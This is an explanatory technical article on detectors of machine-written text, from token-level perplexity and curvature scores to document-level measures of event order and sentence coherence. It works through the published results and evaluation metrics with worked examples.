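# Detecting machine-written long documents from their coherence and structure

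## What the detector has to decide and how its success is measured

Machine-text detection means deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and its rivals, is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. Teachers ask this question about essays, editors about articles, and online platforms about reviews and posts. Many detectors rely on word choice, while document-level detectors use properties of the whole text: which events it reports and in what order, how each sentence follows from the last, and how the parts of the argument or plot fit together.

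In the simplest version of the task, a detector must decide whether a person or a machine wrote a single long text, using only the text itself. A model's owner can make detection easier by embedding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in everything the model produces. But as Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) point out in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, this works only for models whose owners have done so. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, compares detection without such help to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden respondent and guesses whether it is a machine. Unlike the interrogator, a detector has a finished text and cannot question its source for more evidence.

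Schnell also sets out how good any detector could possibly be. Let $P_H(x)$ be the probability that the human source produces the text $x$, and $P_A(x)$ the probability that the AI source does. An ideal detector would know both numbers and pick the larger. It would still go wrong whenever the less likely source happened to be the true one, and if human and machine texts are equally common its error rate is

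$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\min\{P_H(x),\,P_A(x)\},$$

which is half the overlap between the two distributions. No algorithm gets below that. Real detectors usually sit above it, because nobody knows either distribution and because a score boils a whole document down to one number and discards the rest. Document-level methods are an attempt to use evidence that word-by-word scores discard. Length helps them in principle: more text cannot make the ideal detector worse, though nothing guarantees that its error shrinks to zero.

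### Perplexity and the token-level detectors

Most language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything written so far, and a sampling rule picks one. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on running detectors with proprietary models, the token after "President" is "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11. The sampling rule usually has a setting called temperature, $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T=0.5$, "Joe" goes from about three times as probable as "Donald" to about eleven times. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more probable.

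A detector can run the same calculation over a finished text. It passes the text through a language model of its own, since the generator is usually unknown, and records the probability of each token that actually came next. Perplexity summarises those probabilities for a text of $L$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.37, 0.8 and 0.4, the product is 0.0592. The perplexity is the fourth root of the inverse of that product, 2.0, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Replacing "Donald" (0.37) with "Joe" (0.11) raises the perplexity to 2.7, assuming for simplicity that the other probabilities stay the same.

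Machine text tends to have low perplexity because sampling favours probable tokens, while people choose words for what they want to say. This difference persists in ordinary conditions. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared human answers to questions with answers from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, and found that low perplexity alone separated them with an AUROC of about 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

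The earliest detectors of this kind simply set a threshold on the average log-probability of the tokens. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, looked instead at what happens to the probability when the text changes slightly. Their method masks short spans until about 15% of the words are gone, has a second model fill the gaps, repeats this a hundred times, and measures how far the log-probability falls on average:

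$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\log p(\tilde{x})\big],$$

where $\tilde{x}$ stands for the rewritten versions. Machine text tends to lie near a local peak of the model's probability function, so almost any edit makes it less probable. Human text has no such tendency. This drop is the probability curvature. On fake news from the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX it raised AUROC from 0.81, the best earlier method without training, to 0.95.

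Rewriting each document a hundred times takes a lot of computation. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead kept the passage fixed and drew 10,000 alternatives for each token from a model's own predictions. It subtracted the average log-probability of these alternatives from that of the real text and divided the result by the standard deviation. Machine texts scored around 3 and human texts near 0, and the method ran 340 times faster than the rewriting method.

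Neither version of curvature directly accounts for the unknown prompt. If a chatbot is asked for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, its answer will look surprising to anyone who has not seen the request. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the log-perplexity of the text by its cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions for the same text are according to a second, closely related model. An odd subject raises both numbers. The capybara passage had a perplexity well above the average for human writing, but its ratio was 0.73, well below the 0.901 threshold under which text is classified as machine-written.

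These are all token-level detectors: they build their scores from the probabilities of individual tokens.

### How the score comes to point the wrong way

Such detectors rely on machine text being less surprising than human text, which depends partly on the sampling temperature, a setting the detector's user cannot see. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, took 2,000 human texts and had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, write counterparts under 37 different sampling settings. The human texts had a perplexity of 14.3, while the machine texts had a perplexity of 4.1 at a temperature of 0.7, 11.1 at 0.9 and 38.1 at 1.0. Binoculars' AUROC fell from 0.99 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.02 at 1.1.

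An AUROC of 0.02 means that the score still separates the two groups almost perfectly, but with the labels swapped. A second threshold for suspiciously high scores could fix that. It would help less with Fast-DetectGPT, whose AUROC fell to 0.37 at the same temperature and whose scores for the two groups largely overlap. Much of the text generated at temperatures of 1.1 and above is also poor, and at the highest temperatures it is nonsense that any reader would notice. The change between 0.7 and 1.0 is more troubling, because a temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's own distribution unadjusted, and the order of the perplexities has already flipped by then.

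Prompts can also make machine text more surprising than human text, without spoiling the prose. In *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables*, Tian, Pan and Peng (2024) had GPT-4 and Llama 3 write film synopses, news articles and introductions to scientific papers. With direct prompting at a temperature of 0.7, perplexity separated machine synopses from human ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and the machine text had the lower perplexity. At a temperature of 1.0, the AUROC fell to 0.54. When the models instead drafted an outline, expanded it and revised the result, still at 1.0, the AUROC rose to 0.84, but the machine text now had the higher perplexity. The direction also reversed for news. In scientific introductions written from an outline, machine text still had the lower perplexity, with an AUROC of 0.91. A detector used on all these texts together, along with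 paraphrased and edited ones, has to treat either high or low perplexity as the sign of machine text. Under that constraint, perplexity reached an AUROC of only 0.64 for films, 0.57 for news and 0.65 for science.

Detection also depends on the generator's design. Diffusion language models fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025), rephrasings by one such model had a perplexity of 44.6, close to the 43.0 of the human originals, while those by Llama, which writes from left to right, had a perplexity of 18.4. When the models wrote abstracts, however, the diffusion model's text was more predictable than Llama's, so using a diffusion model does not reliably avoid detection.

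Schnell's ideal detector compares the probability of a text under machine authorship with its probability under human authorship. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that a plain perplexity score approximates the first probability and ignores the second, so it measures how typical the text is. Raising the sampling temperature made 86 of 100 previously detected machine texts pass as human, and editing human texts to make them more typical raised their AI scores.

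### The document-level hypothesis

Tian and colleagues started from these failures. They hypothesized that models now match people sentence by sentence but still differ from them in which events they report and in what order. Perplexity is poorly suited to finding such differences because, as Dubois and colleagues note, it measures how well a model predicts each next token and misses higher-level properties such as the coherence of a discourse.

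Document structure might reveal machine authorship for two reasons. First, training rewards local prediction, which may leave a model weaker at planning a whole article. Tian and colleagues suggest this explanation but do not test it. Second, a paraphrase changes the words but mostly leaves the events in place, so a score based on events should survive rewording. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, distinguish content origin (who supplied the ideas and structure) from linguistic surface (who produced the final wording). A document-level detector is meant to identify content origin. If it works as intended, it should label as human a draft that a person wrote and a chatbot only polished, which may not be what every user wants.

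The hypothesis covers both which events a model chooses and how it arranges them, but only the arrangement concerns coherence. A model that favours unusual events would stand out even if it arranged them perfectly, so a detector could do well without measuring order. The hypothesis is also about particular generators. Tian and colleagues tested it in 2024 on GPT-4 and Llama 3. They expected models to take longer to match human writing in high-level structure than in word choice, but did not claim that models never would. Their detector, which scores the sequence of events in a text, is one of several ways to apply the hypothesis.

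### How much training a detector needs

Detectors also differ in what somebody has to fit before they work.

| Kind | What the builder fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training-free | Nothing; an existing language model supplies the score | The Binoculars ratio |
| Human-text-only | A model of human writing, using no machine text | The event-sequence model of Tian and colleagues |
| Lightly tuned | A small model, a few distributions or a threshold, using examples | A perplexity score with a threshold set on labelled texts |
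| Fully trained | A large classifier, using full texts of both kinds | A RoBERTa classifier |

Papers use "zero-shot" for the first three of these, and sometimes for more. Mitchell and colleagues use it only for detectors that need no human or machine samples. Tufts and colleagues allow a zero-shot detector to calibrate its threshold. Tian and colleagues call their detector zero-shot because it never trains on machine text, although they train a small transformer on human articles. Baidya and colleagues even apply the term to fully trained classifiers when they test them on generators absent from the training data.

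The distinction matters because a detector can fail on texts that differ from those it was fitted to. Dubois and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier, a mid-sized neural network for sorting texts, on all their sampling settings at once and got at least 95% accuracy on each. When they replaced only the human texts in the test with news articles from another source, accuracy fell to 72%. A detector fitted to human writing alone doesn't need training data from new generators, but it has no obvious protection against a change in the human texts.

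### Measuring success on ten documents

Suppose two detectors score the same ten documents, six written by people (H) and four by a machine (M). Each row below lists the documents from the most machine-like score to the least.

| Detector | Order of the documents |
|---|---|
| A | H M M M M H H H H H |
| B | M M M H H H H M H H |

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one machine text and one human text, that a detector ranks correctly. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Under detector A, each machine text outranks five of the six human texts, which makes 20 correct pairs. Under B, three machine texts outrank all six human texts and the fourth outranks two, which also makes 20. Both detectors therefore have an AUROC of 20/24, or 0.83.

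To reach a verdict, the detector flags every document that scores above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human texts it flags. The detection rate, also called recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of machine texts it flags. With its threshold just below its fifth-ranked document, A has a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of one in six, or 17%. With its threshold just below its third, B has a detection rate of 75% and no false positives. If no false positives are allowed, B can still detect 75% of machine texts, but A detects none because a person wrote the document it ranks highest.

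Macro-F1 also depends on the threshold. For one class,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the texts the detector correctly puts in that class, $FP$ those it wrongly puts there and $FN$ those it misses. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the human and the machine $F_1$, so a large class cannot hide failure on a small one. A detector that called all ten documents human would be right 60% of the time and have a macro-F1 of only 0.38. At the thresholds above, A gets 8/9 for the machine class and 10/11 for the human class, an average of 0.90. B gets 6/7 and 12/13, an average of 0.89. Macro-F1 thus puts A slightly ahead, although A cannot flag a single machine text without accusing a person first.

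Real detectors show the same disagreement between AUROC and detection rate. Perrone and Romano tested several of them on texts from four open models, setting the false positive rate at 1%. Fast-DetectGPT had a higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.990 against 0.983) but a lower detection rate (91.2% against 93.5%). When the models rewrote human texts instead of writing their own, Fast-DetectGPT still had an AUROC of 0.874 but caught only 30.8% of the rewritten texts. Tufts and colleagues report that a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 on one task caught fewer than 20% of machine-written texts at the same false positive rate.

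AUROC can hide poor performance at low false positive rates because it averages over every possible threshold, including those that would flag half of all human writers. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a weighted version in which the weight falls by half as the false positive rate rises from 0 to 5%. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) gives an extreme example of two detectors with the same average score. One identifies 1% of machine texts with certainty and guesses on the rest, while the other is right 50.5% of the time on all texts. Only the first ever gives a result worth acting on.

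The strictness of the false positive limit is a separate choice, and it changes the reported detection rate. On stories by ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% at a false positive rate of 1% and 98% at 10%. Hans and colleagues held Binoculars to 0.01%, or one human text in ten thousand. Checking such limits requires many human texts. With only six, the false positive rate moves in steps of 17 percentage points. Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, used 150 human texts per dataset, a common size in this field, and reported AUROC. At that size, a 1% limit would allow only one false positive, so the score of the second most machine-like human text would set the threshold.

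## Scoring the sequence of events

To judge whether a text arranges its events as a person would, a detector needs a model of how events follow one another in human writing. Tian and colleagues adapted theirs from *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, in which Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022) investigated whether language models had learned to organise whole documents or only to write fluent sentences. They reduced each document to a short sequence of labels describing its structure, then measured how probable that sequence was under a model of human documents.

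### Latent perplexity

Deng and colleagues treat a document as if its author worked in two stages, first settling on a structure $z$ and then choosing words $x$ to carry it out:

$$P(x)=\sum_{z}P(z)\,P(x\mid z).$$

The structure is a latent variable: it does not appear in the text as such, so a reader or a program has to infer it. If each text has only one possible structure, the sum has a single term and

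$$\log P(x)=\log P(z)+\log P(x\mid z).$$

Here $\log P(z)$ measures how usual the structure is, and $\log P(x\mid z)$ how usual the wording is given that structure. Ordinary perplexity lumps the two together, and the wording dominates because a document has far more words than structural labels. Deng and colleagues keep only the structural term. Averaged over the $m$ labels in the sequence, it gives the latent perplexity:

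$$\mathrm{LatentPPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\log P(z)\Big).$$

This is the perplexity formula with labels in place of tokens. When a text could have several structures, the full definition averages over them, but a detector can use just the most probable one.

An artificial language shows how much the two perplexities can differ. Each document is a chain of 50 hidden states, and each state produces a short string of letters. Deng and colleagues trained a transformer on 51,200 such documents. It predicted the next letter almost as well as possible, with an ordinary perplexity of 2.28 against 1.99 for the process that generated the data. But it put the states in improbable orders, and its latent perplexity was 65, against 44 for the real documents.

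Real documents gave a similar result. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned small models on Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, had them write new ones, and used a classifier to label each section by type. On arXiv papers, GPT-2's output had a latent perplexity of 9.5, compared with 3.9 for human papers. A typical mistake on Wikipedia was to write two consecutive sections of the same type, such as two accounts of a person's career. A version of GPT-2 with 13 times as many parameters had a much better ordinary perplexity on Wikipedia (12.0 versus 15.8) but no better latent perplexity (5.6 versus 5.5).

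Machine text can also have lower latent perplexity than human text. One GPT-2 model, trained with the section titles left in, scored 4.67 on Wikipedia, slightly below the 4.80 of the human articles. Deng and colleagues explain that a generator that favours the most common patterns can look more typical than human documents, some of which are unusual. The results also depend on the choice of label. When Deng and colleagues looked at which topics occur together in a document, instead of the order of its sections, the models matched human writing so closely that a detector would have had little difference to measure.

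### From sentences to a score

Tian and colleagues built a detector that uses event triggers in place of section types. *MAVEN* (2020), a large dataset for event detection, defines an event as a specific occurrence involving participants. An event's trigger is the word or phrase that most clearly expresses it. In the sentence "An executive quit as chief of a company", the trigger is "quit".

1. An extraction program lists the triggers in each text, in order. For films and news this is OmniEvent, an existing model that uses MAVEN's categories. For scientific papers, which had no specialised extractor, Tian and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with a few examples. Another program reduces each trigger to its dictionary form, so that "quit" and "quitting" count as the same event.
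2. A small transformer learns to predict each trigger from the ones before it, using human texts only. It has 62 million parameters, half as many as the smallest GPT-2, and starts from random values.
3. For a new text, the same extractor lists the triggers and the transformer assigns each one a probability. The latent perplexity formula turns these into a score, and a high score suggests a machine.

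The transformer can be small because it has little data to learn from. The film synopses average 673 words and 86 triggers, or about one trigger for every eight words. The 2,178 training synopses contain fewer than 200,000 triggers in total, which is tiny by language-model standards. Tian and colleagues chose the size by starting with a larger network and halving it until results on held-out texts got noticeably worse.

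Suppose a synopsis reads, "Mara returned to the island and quarrelled with her brother over the house. That night the house burned down, and the police arrested him." The triggers are *return*, *quarrel*, *burn* and *arrest*. Say the transformer gives *return* a probability of 0.05 as the first event, then gives *quarrel* 0.02, *burn* 0.01 and *arrest* 0.1, each based on the events before it. The product is one in a million, and the latent perplexity is the fourth root of a million, about 32.

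In another version, Mara returns to the island and reminisces with her brother about the house. He vows to keep it, and they reconcile. If *return*, *reminisce*, *vow* and *reconcile* have probabilities of 0.05, 0.01, 0.002 and 0.01, the latent perplexity is 100. If human synopses score around 35, a detector using that baseline would flag this version as suspicious.

Moving the story from an island to a space station would probably raise the ordinary perplexity of both versions, but it would not change their latent perplexity. This is how the method protects against odd prompts. Replacing "quarrelled" with "argued" would change the latent perplexity, because a trigger is still a word and the transformer gives *argue* its own probability. Latent perplexity therefore still depends on wording, though less than ordinary perplexity does.

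### Adding the token-level score

Latent perplexity was weakest on plain, low-temperature output, which token-level detectors handle best. Tian and colleagues therefore combined it with the curvature score of Fast-DetectGPT, computed with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. If the curvature score indicates with more than 95% confidence that a machine wrote a text, the text receives the highest latent perplexity in its batch; otherwise it keeps its own. In a batch with latent perplexities of 32, 40 and 100, a text at 32 that passed the 95% threshold would move up to 100, the score of the most suspicious text.

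This ranks every text, as AUROC requires. It is hard to apply to a single document, because there is no batch to take a maximum from. Setting a threshold for each score and flagging any text that exceeds either would have much the same effect.

In both versions, a human text that the curvature score wrongly flags goes to the top of the ranking, even if its sequence of events is ordinary. How often this happens depends on the 95% confidence, but Tian and colleagues do not explain how they compute it. If it meant that 5% of human texts are wrongly flagged, no threshold could bring the combined detector's false positive rate below 5%.

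### Results on mixed machine text

The human texts were recent, to reduce the chance that the generators had memorised them. Those in the test sets were 250 Wikipedia synopses of lesser-known films, 218 articles from the *New York Times* and the BBC, and 287 introductions to arXiv papers in economics, quantitative biology and computer science. After a rewrite that changed the names, GPT-4 and Llama 3 each produced counterparts of roughly the same length from details such as the title and first sentence.

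The six sets of machine text were direct answers at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, texts expanded from an outline, revised versions of such texts, and two reworded versions of the revised texts. Pooling all six gave these AUROCs:

| Score | Films | News | arXiv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature alone | 0.646 | 0.750 | 0.734 | 0.710 |
| Latent perplexity alone | 0.976 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.882 |
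| Combined | 0.972 | 0.969 | 0.855 | 0.932 |

The 31% improvement over strong baselines reported in the paper's abstract is the relative gain in average AUROC, which rose 22 points, from 0.710 to 0.932. Latent perplexity alone gives a relative gain of 24%. The combined detector's gain is 50% on films but only 16% on arXiv. On films, the combined detector does slightly worse than latent perplexity alone, as one would expect if the curvature score had moved a few human synopses to the top of the ranking.

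Curvature, like perplexity, changes direction between these sets, which lowers its pooled AUROC. The results look different when separated by how the models wrote. Each cell below gives the AUROC of latent perplexity, then that of curvature, using whichever direction of curvature separates the texts better.

| How the models wrote | Films | News | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, temperature 0.7 | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 0.99 |
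| Direct prompt, temperature 1.0 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.95 |
| Outline, then expansion | 0.98 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.73 / 0.90 |
| Outline, expansion and revision | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.97 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.80 |

Curvature becomes less effective at detection as the writing process becomes more elaborate, while latent perplexity becomes more effective. Latent perplexity also remained effective on the reworded sets. There is no reason to extract events if the only machine-written text expected is plain output at a temperature of 0.7.

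Tian and colleagues included the outline prompts to see whether a model that plans its text first would escape detection, but its text became easier to detect. They suggest, but did not test, that this is because models plan with skeletal outlines and lists of key points, whereas people plan with a theme or the development of a plot in mind. The effect of temperature may have a simpler explanation in the work of Deng and colleagues, which is that a less random generator picks more typical events, so its sequences move closer to the human average.

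Machine text had the higher latent perplexity in all 18 comparisons. The transformer learned only from human sequences, so its score measures distance from human habits. A formulaic machine story can therefore score higher than a human one if people seldom use its formula. This makes the result compatible with earlier comparisons, cited in *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, in which human stories contained more unexpected twists than GPT's.

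### Why the combination fails on plain scientific text

The two-step rule should improve the detector on plain output, where curvature is almost perfect. For news at a temperature of 0.7, it raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.99. For arXiv introductions, it reaches only 0.78, although curvature alone would have given 0.99.

A rough calculation suggests what went wrong. Let $f$ be the share of machine texts that the curvature score sends to the top of the ranking, and suppose that it sends no human texts there and that latent perplexity ranks the remaining texts as well as before. The combined AUROC is then

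$$f+(1-f)\times 0.61,$$

which equals 0.78 when $f$ is 0.44. The same calculation for news, starting from 0.80, gives 0.95. On these assumptions, curvature cleared the 95% bar for nearly all the machine-written news but for fewer than half of the machine-written introductions, even though it ranked almost all of them above the human ones. A lower bar for scientific text would have helped, but somebody would have needed examples of such text to set it.

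### Which property of the text to score

Tian and colleagues also trained their small transformer on four other kinds of sequence. The AUROCs are again for the pooled machine texts:

| Latent variable | Films | News | arXiv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Nouns | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Verbs | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Event types | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
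| Event triggers | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

(The paper gives the arXiv figure for triggers as 0.759 in its main results and 0.768 elsewhere.)

Parts of speech record only each word's grammatical category, such as noun, verb or adjective. Tian and colleagues take the poor results from parts of speech as support for the view that models already match people within the sentence. The film result fits that view, but the news result does not, because the order of parts of speech scored 0.79 there, separating human from machine text better than event types did and about as well as curvature.

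MAVEN sorts triggers into 168 categories called event types. Replacing the triggers with their event types lowered the score by 13 points on films and 16 on news. Tian and colleagues argue that the categories are too general to capture finer differences in meaning. But a trigger is also the word the writer chose for an event, so part of the triggers' advantage may come from vocabulary. A high AUROC also doesn't have to come from the order of events, since the score on films hardly fell when Tian and colleagues shuffled the triggers.

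*Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025) provides independent evidence that models choose different events from people. It compared summaries of the same articles by people and by several language models. All the models often focused on different events from those the human summaries emphasised. Differences in subject matter cannot explain this, because the source articles were the same.

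### Dependence on the extractor

Tian and colleagues give two reasons why latent perplexity did worst on arXiv introductions. First, stories and news reports consist largely of events, while a scientific introduction also states facts and describes techniques, in passages that contain few or no event triggers. Second, the extractor was less reliable on scientific prose, and its mistakes affect both the sequences that the transformer learns from and the sequences that it scores. Consistent with this, a plain list of verbs did as well on arXiv as the triggers that GPT-4 picked out.

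Extraction is difficult in other kinds of text too. In *Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached an F1 of 36% on MAVEN without examples and 64% with them. An answer counted as correct only if both the trigger and the event type were right, so these scores somewhat understate performance for a system that needs only the trigger. *SciEvent* (2025) measured trigger identification in scientific text by word overlap with the correct answer, and the best system, a GPT model with five examples, scored 75%.

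Results for fiction look better. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), three annotators checked the events that a language model had extracted from 30 stories, and a majority accepted 92% of them as main events. That rate doesn't account for any events the model missed. The task was also easier, because the model listed only about 12 events per story, while OmniEvent found 86 triggers in a typical synopsis.

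A detector can work well even with an imperfect extractor, as the film results show, provided the extractor makes similar mistakes on human and machine texts. But the transformer learns the extractor's patterns as well as those of human authors, so anyone who switches to a better extractor has to reprocess all the human training texts and retrain the transformer.

### Dependence on human texts of the same kind

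Tian and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each kind of writing, using about 2,200 to 2,800 human texts for each. A transformer trained on film synopses, which often describe romances and murders, would presumably assign low probabilities to the events in a human-written budget report, giving it a high score and producing a false positive. They tested a mild version of this change by including BBC articles in the test of a detector trained on the *New York Times*, but they do not report the BBC results separately.

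*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) argues for the opposite design, in which a detector learns what machine writing looks like and treats everything else as human. It compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts, and finds that human texts lie farther apart from one another than machine texts do. A detector that learns from one sample of human writing will therefore tend to mistake other human writing for machine writing. The paper studies embeddings rather than event sequences, but its argument bears on the event model, which relies on its human training texts resembling the human texts it will have to judge.

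Access to these human texts may also give the latent score an advantage over Fast-DetectGPT, whose underlying model was not specially prepared for films, news or science. Tian and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by fine-tuning the token-level models on the same texts. They reported the results without fine-tuning because it made detection worse, possibly through overfitting.

### Later tests

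*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) comes closest to a replication. Creanga and Dinu used a sample from M4, a collection of human and machine texts. Most of the machine text in their sample came from Bloomz, an older open model. In place of event triggers, they used every verb found by spaCy, a standard language-processing library. The AUROC was 0.577 on WikiHow instructions, 0.459 on Reddit posts, 0.413 on Wikipedia, 0.393 on peer reviews and 0.385 on arXiv abstracts. In the four genres with an AUROC below 0.5, human texts tended to score as more machine-like than machine texts.

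Creanga and Dinu point out that technical prose tends to express actions as nouns ("analysis" for "analyse"), which a list of verbs misses. They also note that human and machine abstracts contain similar numbers of verbs in similar distributions, and acknowledge that a full event extractor might behave differently. Using verbs in place of extracted events cannot be the whole explanation, though, because verbs alone gave Tian and colleagues an AUROC of 0.78 on arXiv introductions.

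Other differences may matter more. The generator was weaker, the scientific texts were abstracts, and the paper does not describe how the sequence model was trained. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.217 in the same study, so something about these texts or the set-up reversed that score as well. The results are weak evidence against the original detector, but they suggest that a simpler extractor, and the assumption that machine text has the higher latent perplexity, should be tested on the relevant kind of text before anyone relies on them.

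The original tests used text from GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now several generations old, and there appears to be no published test of the full event detector on models from 2025 or 2026. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) later applied the broader idea in a detector that assesses an outline of a document's claims, events and organisation, and it does well on text from recent models. That detector was trained on about 840,000 labelled human and machine documents, whereas the event model was trained on fewer than 3,000 human texts in each genre.

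## Measuring how each sentence follows from the last

Scoring events requires a reliable way to extract them and a text in which things happen. Other detectors measure how closely each sentence relates to the others, so they can be applied to arguments and product reviews as well as stories.

### Links between named entities

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced an early detector of this kind, *CoCo*. It draws on centering theory, a linguistic account in which a text is coherent when its sentences keep returning to the same people, places and things. CoCo finds the named entities in a text and makes each mention a node in a graph. It links different entities within a sentence, and mentions of the same entity in different sentences. "Okafor flew to Oslo. In Oslo, Okafor met Berg" gives five nodes, with four links within sentences and two between them. Liu and colleagues expected machine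 text to have fewer links between sentences.

RoBERTa produces a vector for each mention. A graph neural network, which updates each node using the nodes linked to it, then combines these vectors into a summary of the document. The classifier receives this summary and RoBERTa's usual representation of the text. Training also includes contrastive learning, which moves the representations of texts with the same label closer together and those with different labels further apart.

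In a test on news by GROVER, a 2019 generator, CoCo classified 69.9% of texts correctly after training on only 500 examples, compared with 66.2% for RoBERTa trained without CoCo's additions. With the full training set, CoCo's lead shrank to 0.6 points (88.3% against 87.7%). The graph contributed little to accuracy. In a test with 1,000 examples, accuracy was 77.0% with neither the graph nor contrastive learning, 77.9% with the graph and 78.4% with both.

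The results on GPT-3.5 also count against coherence as the main signal. News written by GPT-3.5 was the easiest to detect, whereas a stronger generator should be harder to detect if detectors relied on incoherence. Even plain RoBERTa classified 99% of texts correctly. Liu and colleagues suspected that detectors recognized GPT-3.5's text by typical phrases several tokens long.

### A graph of sentence similarities

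Two sentences can be closely related without sharing a name, so *Relational Over-Regularization* (Park and Kim, 2026) compares sentence embeddings. Its detector, the Cross-Source Stylometric Fingerprint Graph (CSFG), uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Here is an invented text of five sentences:

1. The ferry to the island stopped running in March.
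2. The operator blamed the cost of repairs.
3. Repairs had cost the operator two million the year before.
4. My aunt keeps her old tickets in a biscuit tin.
5. She expects the ferry back by summer.

Suppose the ten pairs have these similarities:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **2** | | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **3** | | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **4** | | | | 0.5 |

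They average 0.4. CSFG subtracts this average, $\bar\sigma$, from each similarity to get the transition deviation:

$$\delta_{ij}=\mathrm{sim}(s_i,s_j)-\bar\sigma.$$

The deviations for the four pairs of neighbouring sentences are +0.2, +0.5, −0.2 and +0.1. The deviation is +0.5 where sentence 3 largely repeats sentence 2, and −0.2 where the text jumps to the aunt.

The transition variance summarises how uneven the neighbouring similarities are. Here they are 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.55, so the variance is

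$$\frac{0.05^2+0.35^2+0.35^2+0.05^2}{4}=0.0625.$$

A text with similarities between neighbouring sentences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 has the same mean but a variance of only 0.0025. An average coherence score would not show the difference.

CSFG builds a graph of the sentences instead of applying a threshold to this variance. It links each sentence to its neighbours and to any other sentence with a similarity above 0.6, so sentence 1 is also linked to sentence 5. Each link has four numbers: the similarity, the distance between the sentences as a share of the text, a flag that is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, and the deviation. These are 0.9, 0.25, 1 and +0.5 for the link from 2 to 3, and 0.7, 1, 0 and +0.3 for the link from 1 to 5.

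The network first represents each sentence by its 768-number RoBERTa embedding and ten measures of style, such as the share of hedging words and the density of commas. It then updates each representation over three rounds, using the linked sentences and the numbers on the links. A small classifier uses the average and maximum of the final representations across all sentences to predict whether the document is machine-written.

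The network also predicts the source of each text during training. Park and Kim say that this discourages reliance on the quirks of particular generators. But their training formula rewards the network for telling the sources apart, which could have the opposite effect.

### How well the variance alone separates the texts

Park and Kim hypothesize that training makes language models tend to keep each sentence close to the previous one, with sharp spikes in similarity at paragraph boundaries, restatements of the topic and stock transitions. To test this, they measured transition variance in 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts from each of four benchmarks. Average transition variance was higher for machine text in all four.

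They report the size of the difference as a rank-biserial correlation, $r$. This is the share of human–machine pairs in which the machine text has the higher variance, minus the share in which the human text does. It converts directly to AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

| Benchmark | Human variance (millionths) | Machine variance (millionths) | $r$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
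| MULTITuDE | 1.13 | 2.12 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| M4 | 2.52 | 3.06 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| AIGTBench | 1.95 | 2.84 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

These separations are weak. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, the best threshold would classify only 58% to 64% of texts correctly. A single threshold for all four benchmarks would do worse, because the human texts in M4 have a higher average variance than the machine texts in HC3 or MULTITuDE.

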